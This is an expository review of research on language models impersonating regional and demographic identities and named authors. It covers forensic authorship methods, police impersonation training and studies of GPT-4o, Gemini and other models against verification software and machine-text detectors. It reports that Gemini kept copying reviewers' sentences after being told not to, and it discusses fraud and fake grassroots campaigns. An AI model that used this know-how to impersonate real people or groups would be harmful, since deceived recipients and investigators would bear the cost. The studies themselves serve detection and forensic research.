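# Measuring how convincingly language models impersonate demographic and regional identities

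## What it means to pass as a member of a group in writing

Persona mimicry is writing that leads readers to believe the writer is a particular person or belongs to a particular group. Novelists, forgers and undercover police officers have long practised it, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it on request. A user enters a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person, and the model writes in the voice of, for example, a Glasgow pensioner or a Texan student. Whether the result is convincing depends on who reads it and what they check.

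Take an invented comment under a local news story, from someone who presents as a retired resident of Akron, Ohio:

> Lived in Akron 68 years, 31 of them at Goodyear. City crew dug up the devil strip out front in April and it still needs fixed. As a senior on a pension I am voting no on this levy.

Passing as a member of a group in writing depends partly on language forms. "Devil strip" is a local name for the grass between pavement and road, and "needs fixed", where most Americans would write "needs to be fixed", is common in Ohio and neighbouring states. It also depends on local or lived knowledge, such as whether a levy is on the ballot this year, whether a crew dug up a particular street in April, or how somebody with 31 years at a tyre company would talk about it. A writer can also simply claim membership with a phrase like "as a senior", which anybody can type.

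A writer can easily have one of these components without the others. A neighbour who moved from Oregon ten years ago has the knowledge but may use none of the forms, and an imitator can use the right forms and still get the levy wrong. The bare claim of membership is the weakest component and may even mislead an imitator. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) points out that explicit mentions of an identity, such as "the Asian person", tend to occur more in text about a group than in text by its members.

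### Individuals, groups and stereotypes

Linguists call the language habits of one individual an idiolect. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard holds that every native speaker has one, but Grant (2022), who quotes him in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, treats this as a claim that still needs evidence. An unusual combination of ordinary words usually distinguishes a writer, rather than a single odd word. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Unabomber, the American who sent letter bombs and a long manifesto. Twelve ordinary items, among them "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", together tied the manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings.

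A sociolect is the set of language habits shared by a social group, such as a class, an ethnic group or a generation. A regional dialect is the vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation typical of a place. Investigators use both to infer a writer's background from a text. In 1995, when the author of the Unabomber manifesto was still unknown, the linguist Roger Shuy inferred from the text that the writer was a native English speaker aged forty to sixty who had grown up around Chicago. Grant calls this profile remarkably accurate. In another case, Shuy took the phrase "devil strip" as a sign that the writer had ties to Akron.

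Persona mimicry deliberately produces the markers that this kind of inference relies on. Grant interprets such markers cautiously, as showing strong contact with a community and possibly membership in it. Language models are trained on writing from a great many communities, so contact is now much weaker evidence of membership. Famous markers are the weakest evidence, because an outsider can pick them up from a retelling. The journalist who described the Akron case in print in 2012 miswrote the term as "devil's strip", and the fact checkers missed the error.

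Passing as a member of a group requires a less exact match than passing as a particular person. Someone impersonating Kaczynski has to match one person's habits, and a sceptic can compare the result with his real letters. To pass as a retired Akron resident, a writer only has to stay within the range of styles found among thousands of people, some of whom write like newspaper editors. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, define African American English as a variety that many African Americans use, though not all do, and some other people use it too. A message from an African American writer can therefore be authentic without containing any features of that variety.

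Passing as a member of a group is difficult because the group's writing differs from its reputation. Grant and MacLeod observe in *Assuming Identities Online* that people have rigid beliefs about how teenage girls write, but the girls choose among many linguistic resources in complicated ways. Even the abbreviations associated with instant messaging are rarer there than people think. An imitator who relies on a group's reputation produces a caricature, which overuses the group's best-known features or themes and understates the variety within it. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of caricature in simulated personas, warns that this makes diverse groups appear homogeneous.

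*Large language models that replace human participants* compared the output of four models with text by members of a group writing as themselves and text by outsiders imitating them. The models' output was significantly closer to the outsiders' text in 23 of 24 comparisons for the persona of a White person, and in 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which tested five models, found that self-descriptions by nonbinary personas varied less in meaning than those by male personas.

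Readers cannot detect this kind of flattening from a single comment. Some retired people in Akron do mention Goodyear and complain about levies, so one caricature may match a real person. But five hundred comments that all mention Goodyear do not resemble what a city's residents would write. A fair test of group mimicry therefore has to examine sets of texts as well as single ones.

### Four measures

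Researchers mostly judge imitations by asking readers, by counting dialect features, by authorship verification or by running a machine-text detector.

The most direct way to test whether writing passes is to ask readers. One would expect insider judges, readers who belong to the imitated group, to be harder to fool. The best direct evidence concerns speech. Goodman and Foley (2025), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, collected 28,100 judgements from 2,033 volunteers who listened to recordings. Listeners who spoke one of the seven British and Irish accents in the study had a 62% to 70% probability of answering correctly, compared with 50% to 57%, barely above guessing, for listeners in other English-speaking countries. But natives of Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow produced most of the advantage, and speakers of Received Pronunciation, the English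 prestige accent, did no better than outsiders. Belonging to a group therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can detect imitations of it, and writing offers fewer cues than a voice.

Sandoval and colleagues found that Black American judges rated African American English text from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral to be as authentic as transcripts of real speech, once the prompt included genuine examples. Such a result shows that the text convinced those readers, but not that it reproduces the group's habits accurately. Outsiders may also accept a caricature that insiders would laugh at.

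Whether a text sounds like someone from Akron is also a separate question from whether a machine wrote it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) reports that untrained readers typically perform near chance at detecting machine-written text, and that the reasons people give for suspecting a text don't prove its origin. Practice seems to help a good deal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles.

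A dialect feature is a form that is more common in one variety of a language than in another, such as leaving out "is" in "she fun". Analysts count how often features occur per thousand words and compare the rate with that in a reference corpus of authentic texts by the group. Coulthard made such a comparison for the appeal over Derek Bentley's murder conviction. Bentley's supposed confession used the order "I then". Ordinary speakers in a 1.5-million-word corpus of spoken English preferred "then I", while "I then" was typical of police officers.

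Counting linguistic features shows whether an imitation overuses or underuses them, provided that the reference corpus is in the same genre; rates from interviews are a poor standard for Facebook comments. Counting does not show whether the features appear in the right places. *DiaLLM* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write in three varieties of English, including Indian and British. GRPO, a reward-based training method, produced the highest density of dialect features, but an automatic judge built on Phi-4 rated its output the least dialectal in all three varieties.

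Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote a disputed text and a set of known texts. Most automatic versions rest on stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting or modelling words, punctuation and grammar. Analysts favour function words such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers choose them largely without attention and their frequency depends little on topic. They also count n-grams, which are runs of a given number of letters or words. A classic measure is Burrows's Delta:

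1. For each of the commonest words, calculate a z-score for each text: how many standard deviations the word's frequency lies above or below the average for the whole collection.
2. Take the difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring its sign. If "the" scores +1.0 in one text and −0.5 in the other, the difference is 1.5.
3. Average these differences over all the words. A small Delta means a similar style.

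Newer systems use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated one such system on Amazon reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, and an imitation succeeds if its distance from the imitated author's writing is below that.

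A group has no single author whose writing a comment can be compared with, so this measure is little help in judging whether one comment could come from Akron. It is more useful for checking whether one person wrote the comments of forty supposed residents, or whether a new person has taken over an account.

A machine-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It does not test whether the writer belongs to the group they claim to belong to. It may flag a complaint that a real Akron pensioner asked a chatbot to tidy up, and it should clear one typed entirely by a hired writer abroad who is posing as an Akron pensioner.

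The measures test different things, so a text can pass one and fail another. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave GPT-4o five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. For business emails, verification models accepted 96% of the imitations as the target author's work, while the detector GPTZero classed only 17% as human. For blogs, the figures were 19% and under 1%. The 96% overstates how well the model imitated each author, because the verifiers still accepted 85% of its emails when it had only the summary. The verifiers compared each imitation with an email that had the same content, so much of the apparent match in style may have been a match in topic and format.

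### Weighing the evidence

Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival one.

LR = Pr(evidence | hypothesis 1) ÷ Pr(evidence | hypothesis 2)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a form like "needs fixed" appears in 60 of every 1,000 comments by older Akron residents and 4 of every 1,000 by other Americans. The form is then 15 times as likely in a comment by an older Akron resident, which is a likelihood ratio of 15. If the odds that the writer was an older Akron resident were 1 to 5 before reading a comment with this form, they become 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, afterwards. The ratio alone does not give the probability that the writer belongs to the group, because that also depends on the starting odds.

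The choice of alternative matters just as much. If the alternative is a language model told to write as an Akron retiree, and the model uses the form in 60 comments out of 100, the ratio falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 0.1. The same two words are then ten-to-one evidence against the writer being a real resident. An analyst who considers only human alternatives would take the model's overuse of the form as strong evidence of authenticity.

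For a yes-or-no test such as a detector, the true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. If a model wrote 200 of 10,000 comments, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 180 machine-written comments and 98 human-written ones, so about a third of the flagged comments would be human-written. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag 490 human-written comments, nearly three quarters of all those flagged.

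Real detectors can do far worse. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas in which openly available detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as machine-generated. Mikros reports high false positive rates for people writing English as a second language, which is a problem when the disputed persona is an immigrant. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, such as having to follow a rigid template in a formal register, rather than from the group itself.

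### Adjusting to the other party

A retired Akron resident writes differently to different people, which the discussion so far has not considered. Communication accommodation theory, developed by the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues, describes why people adjust their language to whomever they are addressing. Moving toward the other person's style is called convergence, and according to the theory people do it to gain liking and build rapport. Moving away is called divergence, and it marks distance or loyalty to one's own group. Speakers can also overdo the adjustment and sound patronising or mocking, as when a visitor to Texas starts saying "y'all" in every sentence. Sandoval and colleagues asked their judges whether a text sounded like mockery because of this danger.

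A commenter in Akron might write "needs fixed" to a neighbour, avoid it in a letter to the mayor, and exaggerate the dialect for a columnist from New York. An imitator in a live conversation therefore has to vary the persona as a member would, because a perfectly constant dialect could arouse suspicion. Police officers who take over someone else's account face the same problem.

Language style matching measures convergence by comparing how often two parties use eight kinds of function word. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) applied it to chatbots in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*. The score for each kind is 1 minus the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum (plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero), and the final score is the average across the eight kinds. If articles make up 8% of one party's words and 6% of the other's, the score for articles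 is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94. A high score shows adaptation to a partner but not membership in any group.

### Misuse and legitimate use

People trust others partly because they share an identity, and Goodman and Foley suggest that accents help listeners decide whom to trust. This makes the ability to pass as a member of a group useful for deception. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in 2023 that language models could aid fraud and phishing by copying the style of particular individuals or groups. Gupta and Ishihara give the example of a message that appears to come from a manager or a relative. That scammer has to imitate a specific person the victim knows, while a romance scammer only has to pass as a plausible type of person.

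Faking grassroots opinion depends less on each text and more on the whole set. Several hundred versions of the Akron comment could make opposition to a levy look widespread. Each version would only have to convince someone who glanced at it, though readers might notice that the versions are too similar. Infiltrating a closed forum is probably the hardest task, since insiders can ask questions for weeks and will notice missing knowledge sooner than a missing dialect feature.

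The legitimate uses are just as varied. Novelists and screenwriters need characters who do not all talk like their author. Writers at risk can disguise their style to avoid being identified, and police officers pose as children to catch abusers.

Developers also build assistants that speak a user's dialect, though users don't always want them to. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans, who mostly wanted mainstream English for email and other formal tasks, and a choice in casual ones. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked native speakers of six dialects to compare two styles of assistant reply, one restrained and the other in the style of a user's own messages. They preferred the restrained style in about 81% of pairs and the other in 4%, objecting to exaggerated touches such as "youse" and a filler "like".

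Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents or whole populations. This requires more than most deception does, because the simulated people must differ from one another as much as real people do. A thousand individually believable answers would still give a false picture of the group's opinions if they leaned toward the same stereotype.

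## Police officers trained to write as someone else

Some police officers have to impersonate a specific person in live chats with someone who has already chatted with that person. This is harder than passing as a resident of a particular city. In England and Wales, once a child who was groomed online is safe, a specialist officer can get authority to continue the child's conversations to identify and arrest the suspect. Officers can also take over an arrested offender's account to investigate that person's contacts. The forensic linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod have developed methods for this work since 2009. They call the task authorship synthesis, which involves analysing how a person writes so that an impersonator can reproduce it.

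In their project, Assuming Identities Online, Grant and MacLeod wanted to find out how much linguistic description an impersonator needs and how reliably people notice that a new writer has taken over. Real chat logs were poorly suited to this because they are distressing and legally restricted, and researchers cannot vary how long an officer prepares in a live case. They therefore designed an experiment in which volunteers impersonated one another in ordinary conversation.

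### The switch experiment

The study had 36 participants: 12 undergraduates at the start of an English Language course, 12 postgraduates in forensic linguistics and 12 trainee undercover officers. They worked in teams of three over Yahoo! Messenger and swapped roles after each chat.

1. The Judge sits alone and chats with the Interlocutor for 15 minutes, knowing that an impersonator will take over at some point.
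2. The Interlocutor chats as themselves, out of the Judge's sight. At some point they hand the keyboard to the Impersonator and write down the time. The researchers advised against switching in the first or last five minutes.
3. The Impersonator carries on as the Interlocutor. Those who fooled their judge entered a prize draw.
4. The Judge records when the switch happened, how confident they are and what gave it away.

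Each team did this in three sessions, with more preparation each time. In the first session, the Impersonator sat with their back to the screen until the switch. In the "over-the-shoulder" session, they watched the Interlocutor type. For the "homework" session, they had about a week to study transcripts of the Interlocutor's earlier chats, and could keep their notes beside them. The judges were warned, which resembles undercover work, where officers have to assume that the person they are writing to is suspicious.

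The 2016 article omits the experiment's main results: how often judges placed the switch correctly, how confident they were, and how much the preparation helped. The article alone therefore gives no detection rate to compare with a model's. *Experimental Results*, a chapter of Grant and MacLeod's 2020 book on the project, addresses all three questions.

Any accuracy score from this design should also be compared with guessing. The switch normally fell in the middle five minutes, and participants who had already played one of the other roles knew that. If switches were spread evenly across those five minutes, a judge who always answered "seven and a half minutes" would be within a minute of the correct time in 40% of chats. The homework session used transcripts from the earlier sessions, so it had to come last, and a better performance there could reflect practice as well as preparation.

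Grant and MacLeod reported that inconsistent spelling and punctuation aroused the judges' suspicion first, but 69% of the undergraduates' judgements mentioned timing or message length. Undergraduates preparing to impersonate someone, however, concentrated on capital letters, punctuation and similar surface features. The postgraduates also made notes on what the person's messages were meant to achieve and how they handled changes of topic.

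### What the training changed

The officers' national course, called Pilgrim, includes a session of three to four hours on language. Its content largely follows a scheme by the linguist Susan Herring, and trainees fill in a form about their target at three levels:

- Structure covers vocabulary, spelling, abbreviations and punctuation.
- Meaning covers what each message does. Trainees separate statements, questions, requests, promises or threats, expressions of feeling, and bare acknowledgements such as "ok".
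- Interaction covers which topics the person raises, develops or avoids, how long their turns are, and how they open and close a chat.

In a 2017 article on the linguistic levels of identity assumption, MacLeod and Grant compared trainees' chats from before this teaching with the same trainees' chats three months later. In the exercise, trainees have two hours to study about thirty pages of a teenage girl's real chats, then write as her to an instructor who plays the suspect she had been chatting with online.

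| Feature | The girl's own chats | Trainees before | Trainees after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wht" for "what" | 100% | 12% | 43% |
| Dropping the final g, as in "lookin" | 18% | almost 90% | just under 70% |
| "yes" in its standard spelling | 9% of all forms of the word | never | some use |
| "yeh" for "yes" | never | 14% | still the second most common form |
| "lol" | never | used by five of seven trainees | once in six chats |

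Before the training, the officers wrote the way people imagine teenagers write. Afterwards they wrote more like the girl, but they still used "what" more often than "wht" and kept using "yeh", which she never used. An impersonator can pick up a striking form from a quick read, but it is much harder to notice, without counting, that a form never occurs in thirty pages. MacLeod and Grant were developing software to profile a person's spellings, turn length and types of message from a transcript.

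The trainees had more trouble with meaning. The girl mostly used a fairly even mix of statements, questions and instructions. Several trainees instead asked long runs of questions, as officers do in interviews, because they needed a phone number and a meeting place. Some still did this after the training. The instructors noticed, and one complained in role, "you askin a lot today". After the training, the instructors complained less about language and found other grounds for suspicion. One asked whether the girl had hurt her hand, because she was typing more slowly.

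These results come from six chats before the training and six after it. The trainees impersonated the same girl both times, and no comparison group repeated the exercise without the training, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But all six later chats passed from one trainee to another halfway through, which should have made it harder to keep the style consistent.

Aston University reported that, in a field simulation, training could cut an officer's chances of detection from 75% to 25%. The figures appear in a case study for the REF, the national assessment of British university research, and universities write these case studies to show their research at its best. If the figures come from a group of 12, like the police group in the switch experiment, detections fell from nine to three.

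### Short messages and long correspondences

Undercover officers have to keep up an imitation for an hour or more, but some impersonators need only a message or two. De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen (2023), in *Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages*, asked 120 Dutch students to write first as themselves and then from the phone of a friend, "Lieke". In the story, Lieke had died in dubious circumstances while staying with them, and they had to persuade her mother or a friend that she had gone camping. Some students only had to disguise their own style, while others had to imitate Lieke's. The second group had 15 minutes to study two and a half to three pages of a real student's conversations and could keep the pages while writing.

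When the students had no examples to imitate, their disguised messages did not differ significantly from their normal ones in length, punctuation or number of emojis, although changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the averages. They changed their writing considerably once they had examples. Only four imitators opened with a greeting that Lieke had not used. One of them copied the wrong person, writing "Hey lief!" ("hey sweetheart"), which was how Lieke's mother addressed her.

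Between 95% and 98% of the imitated messages contained an emoji, compared with 53% to 64% of the students' normal messages. Lieke used emojis in about a quarter of her messages to her mother and half of those to her friend. The students may have overused emojis, but they were fitting a whole explanation into one or two messages, while Lieke was sending short messages in a live chat.

The linguist Dern argued in 2008 that imitating a specific person is the hardest form of disguise. De Boer and colleagues suggest that examples make it easier, because seeing someone else's choices makes writers aware of their own. But their test was undemanding, since most participants were young women imitating another young woman, nothing was at stake, and the messages averaged 30 to 40 words. In a study of real forensic texts from the German federal police, writers tended to slip back into their usual style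 towards the end of longer texts. The Dutch article also leaves open whether the imitations would have fooled Lieke's mother.

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then sent emails in her name, and this longer correspondence gave him away. She used semicolons often and he used few, so he added them, but the emails ended up with far more than analysts had found in her writing. Roemling and Grieve (2024) explain in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* that he had missed her grammatical pattern for placing semicolons and followed his own. A simple count would have made him look less likely to be the writer, because it would have shown only that the writer used semicolons heavily, as Debbie did.

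An analyst who already suspects the husband might find such a pattern because they are looking for it. Grant and Grieve (2022) describe in *The Starbuck Case* how they divided the work to reduce this risk. Grieve did the analysis with restrictions on which texts he received, and Grant wrote the expert report. They believe such precautions can reduce unconscious bias but perhaps never remove it.

### Why impersonators slip

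Grant and MacLeod explain such slips by drawing on two views of identity. Forensic linguists often treat a person's language as a product of their background, while many discourse analysts hold that people perform their identities in each conversation, choosing among the styles available to them. Neither view explains impersonation well on its own. A middle-aged officer could never write as a teenager if background fixed a person's language, and the officer would have no stable person to imitate if people created their identities afresh in every conversation.

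Grant and MacLeod, in *Resources and constraints in linguistic identity performance* (2018), propose that people perform identity using four kinds of resource: their language history, their physical self (including the brain), the setting, and the other people involved. Each resource also limits what they can do. For example, nobody can perform in a dialect they have never learned. The setting and the people involved can change from one conversation to the next, while language history and the body change slowly and keep a person recognisable.

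Investigators can mistake a change in who receives messages for a change in who writes them. Amanda Birks often ended her text messages with "Xxx", and when this became rare after a certain point, investigators took it as a sign that someone else was writing. Her husband had indeed taken over the phone, but "Xxx" became rare because she had used it only with close family, and fewer of the later messages went to them.

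An impersonator has to adopt the target's habits and suppress their own. Grant and MacLeod predict that less skilled impersonators will fail to suppress their own habits and will produce a mixture, which they call leakage. In one example from their experiments, the target used commas between clauses and no initialisms such as "lol", while the impersonator normally did the reverse. Writing as the target, the impersonator added some of the commas but could not entirely stop using initialisms. Grant and MacLeod acknowledge that this is far from proving the theory. Starbuck's semicolons and the officers' runs of questions also fit the theory well.

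### Which limits a language model shares

The biggest difference between a language model and a person is the language each has been exposed to. Most people write only a few varieties well, but a model's training text contains a great many, so a well-known form will rarely be completely new to it. The model would still need a transcript, as the officers and the Dutch students did, to learn that one particular girl always wrote "wht".

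A model may also leak its own style when it writes as somebody else, because developers train chatbots towards a tidy, helpful default that the model has to suppress. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPTZero rejected most of GPT-4o's imitated emails, which is consistent with leakage. But a detector may respond to statistical traces that no human correspondent would notice, so this result does not show that a human judge would have rejected the emails.

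The physical limits mostly do not apply to a language model. Thinking about spelling does not tire it or slow its typing, and its operator can add whatever delay seems natural. If the operator forgets, long replies will arrive faster than anyone can type. Timing, the cue the undergraduates relied on so heavily, would therefore help a judge mainly when the operator had forgotten to add a delay.

The setting constrains a model much as it constrains an officer. A model instructed to get a phone number has to ask for one, even when the person it is imitating would not. It also cannot refer to last week's phone call if there is no mention of the call in its transcript.

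### A switch test for models

The switch experiment needs few changes to test a model. A real person chats with a judge, and at a random moment a model takes over. The model can start with no examples, with the conversation so far, or with a long transcript, matching the experiment's three kinds of preparation. For group identities, the Interlocutor could be a real Akron retiree, and the model could continue with only a description of such a person. The judge can compare what follows with a sample of authentic writing, which readers who rate single texts usually lack.

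Some chats should contain no switch. Grant and MacLeod's judges knew that every chat had one, so the experiment cannot show how often people suspect a genuine partner. If the switch could come at any point in the 15 minutes, a judge who always guessed the midpoint would be right about 13% of the time instead of 40%, but in some chats the judge would have very little time with the real person before the switch. Experimenters would also have to equalise reply times, or judges may detect the model by its speed rather than its style.

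Testing human impersonators in the same set-up would provide a baseline for the models. A model that fooled half its judges would be more convincing than students who fooled a tenth of theirs, but less convincing than students who fooled nine tenths. Grant has deposited the students' transcripts with the UK Data Service, in 30 files of three chats each, and the book chapter he wrote with MacLeod covers the judges' scores. Aston's detection rates for police officers, 75% before training and 25% after it, are a provisional baseline until someone tests officers and models with the same judges.

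## Imitating a named individual against forensic tests

Jamie Starbuck imitated Debbie for almost three years, but his imitation failed when compared with her real emails. Convincing recipients is different from withstanding that kind of analysis, and researchers have tested language models on both. In the test by Wang and colleagues, verification models accepted 96% of GPT-4o's imitated emails. Yet in *IMPersona* (2025), by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, people who knew the person being imitated accepted only 5% of GPT-4o's chats. Much of the difference comes from what each test compares.

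### How software compares a text with its supposed author

LambdaG, a method that Nini, Halvani and colleagues proposed in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (2024), calculates a likelihood ratio from grammar alone:

1. Mask the content. The program replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a label and keeps the function words and punctuation. "I would have called, but the phone was dead" becomes "I would have VERB, but the NOUN was ADJECTIVE".
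2. Model the grammar. From the author's known texts, masked in the same way, the program estimates how likely each item is to follow the few items before it. It does the same with texts by other people.
3. Compare. For each item in the disputed text, the program divides the probability under the author's model by the probability under the other people's, and multiplies the results together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the author follows a comma with "but" 12% of the time and other people do so 3% of the time. That "but" contributes a factor of 4. If the next item is half as common in the author's writing as in other people's, the running ratio falls to 2.
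4. Calibrate. Neighbouring words depend on one another, so the raw product exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Analysts rescale it using pairs of texts whose authorship they already know.

The masking keeps the subject of a text from being mistaken for its style. Methods that count short runs of letters can make this mistake. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" but also in "grief therapy", so two texts about grief therapy may look like one person's work.

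The choice of comparison writers matters as well. Nini and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation of the impostors method, which checks whether a disputed text resembles the suspect's writing more than other people's. In cases involving chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time when the other people's texts were also chat logs, but only 54% of the time, little better than guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles.

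LUAR is a neural system that measures the distance between texts. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained it to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people further apart. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains that the network encodes separate excerpts of an author's writing and combines them into a single list of numbers. This also works for authors whose writing was not in the training data.

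Nobody defines what each number in LUAR's output represents, so an analyst cannot trace a verdict to a particular semicolon or "but". The numbers may also reflect an author's favourite subjects. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which examined networks of this kind, cautions that completely separating style from topic may not be possible.

### GPT-4o against six methods

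Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested six authorship verification methods, including LambdaG and LUAR, on imitations by GPT-4o. They used text messages and chats by 46 people, tweets by 60 users in the UK, and emails by 76 employees of Enron, an American company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. GPT-4o received samples of the target's writing and had to rewrite somebody else's text in the target's style. Within each collection, every imitation started from the same text, so differences in content could not explain why one imitation scored better than another.

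The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence request. In self-prompting, GPT-4o wrote its own instructions for imitating the target author and then followed them. The role-playing prompt told the model it was a specialist in mimicry and listed features to watch, such as phrasal verbs, rare words and misspellings. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o proposed three plans, voted on them over five rounds, wrote five versions from the winning plan and voted again.

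The vast majority of likelihood ratios favoured an author other than the person being imitated, and none of the elaborate prompts produced consistently better imitations than the one-sentence request. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. AdHominem, a neural method, was the least decisive, with many ratios close to 1, which favours neither side.

LUAR and a similar network called STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected texts by real people other than the target. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of other employees' emails. It was therefore poor at telling Enron employees apart, though much better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations.

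Zeng and Nini offer an explanation. They cut the texts to equal length and compared their variety in three ways:

- The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the dog" has three different words out of five, or 0.6.
- Entropy measures how unpredictable the words are.
- Compressed size shows how far a program can shrink a text by exploiting its repetitions.

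On all three measures, and in all three collections, GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the target's own. People tend to reuse the same phrases, and methods that count sequences of words or letters depend on this repetition. The explanation is plausible, but Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's settings for randomness and repetition at their defaults. Rerunning the methods on less varied GPT-4o output would test it.

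They also suggest that LUAR and STAR may have worked partly as machine-text detectors. In a real case, such a method could wrongly indicate that someone didn't write an email because they had asked a chatbot to polish it.

LambdaG, which ignores most vocabulary, shows less sign of this. It rejected the imitations slightly less often than it rejected texts by other real people, so GPT-4o may have picked up a little of the target's grammar. Zeng and Nini removed emojis from the messages and tweets and put the tweets in lower case, so the experiment could not test how well GPT-4o copied emoji use in either, or capitalization in the tweets.

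Their results apply to an impersonator who only writes prompts. Alperin and colleagues found in 2025 that verification systems were more vulnerable to strategic attacks.

### Copying mistaken for style

Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, had ChatGPT imitate 50 Amazon reviewers and found that it often reverted to words and expressions typical of its own writing. Version 4 imitated the reviewers only modestly better than version 3.5.

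Gupta and Ishihara then tested six models available in December 2025 and January 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 in its standard and Pro versions. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 with the most consistent style. For each text, a model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new review of a kind of product the examples did not cover. Two sets of examples and two prompts per reviewer produced 400 texts per model, or 2,400 in total.

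They scored the reviews with LUAR, which gave averages of 0.197 for the same author and 0.371 for different authors. An imitation passes if it scores below 0.265. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged 0.300, which misses the threshold but is about 40% of the way from the different-author average to the same-author average.

Individual texts varied around that average, and 32.5% of Gemini's passed. Claude Opus 4.5's texts averaged 0.377, no closer than a stranger's, and 2.5% passed. For Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.5% passed, and none did for the two GPT models or DeepSeek.

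An imitation could pass without being a close match. The threshold suits reviewers in general, but these 100 were so consistent that their own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. An imitation 0.25 away from the examples would pass, even though that is nearly twice as far.

Gupta and Ishihara also checked whether Gemini had reused the reviewers' sentences. Gemini wrote 200 reviews with each of two prompts. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the examples. With a longer prompt that included an instruction not to copy any sentences or phrases, it still copied 690. Under both prompts, it copied between three and four sentences per review on average. When they compared three of each person's real reviews with the same person's other three, they found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 reviewers.

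Some were stock phrases, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". Gemini adapted others to the new product, changing one reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" to "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

A copied sentence keeps its author's habits, so LUAR will place the text near that author even if the model cannot write a new sentence in the same style. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that reuse largely explains Gemini's lead. In support, Gemini came closest to the reviewers whose examples it shared the most words with, a pattern no other model showed. But they did not remeasure the distances without the copied sentences, which would show how many of Gemini's passes depended on them.

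A fraudster may not care whether a model has learned a person's style or copied their phrases, since a familiar phrase could reassure a relative either way. But copied sentences have to fit the new message, and an investigator who finds the source texts can search them for matches.

The other models, by contrast, reused too little of their examples' wording. GPT 5.2 shared only two or three sentences with its examples, depending on the prompt, and Claude shared 11 to 17. Real reviewers reuse their own phrases more than that. This is consistent with Zeng and Nini's finding that GPT-4o's writing was too varied.

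The most consistent reviewers were the easiest to imitate, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. The effect of consistency may be partly arithmetic, since no text can be close to three reviews that are far from one another. Either way, the pass rates would probably be lower for typical reviewers than for the 100 that Gupta and Ishihara chose.

### Why the kind of text matters

Wang and colleagues compared genres using texts by 400 people and six models, the newest from 2025. When the models had five samples of a person's writing, verification models accepted 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and about 96% of the emails. They accepted 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts and only 17% to 21% of the blog posts.

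The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the six models. It also includes a second test, in which software picked the five most likely authors from the 50 to 150 people in that genre.

| Genre | Accepted as the target's, no samples | Accepted, five samples | Target among five likeliest authors, no samples | Target among five likeliest, five samples | Target among five likeliest, genuine texts |
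|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the model did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's work. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the summary given to the model revealed the subject. For emails, the samples doubled the rate at which the software listed the right author, although the rate was still higher for genuine emails. Blog imitations also improved with samples, but they still scored far below genuine posts.

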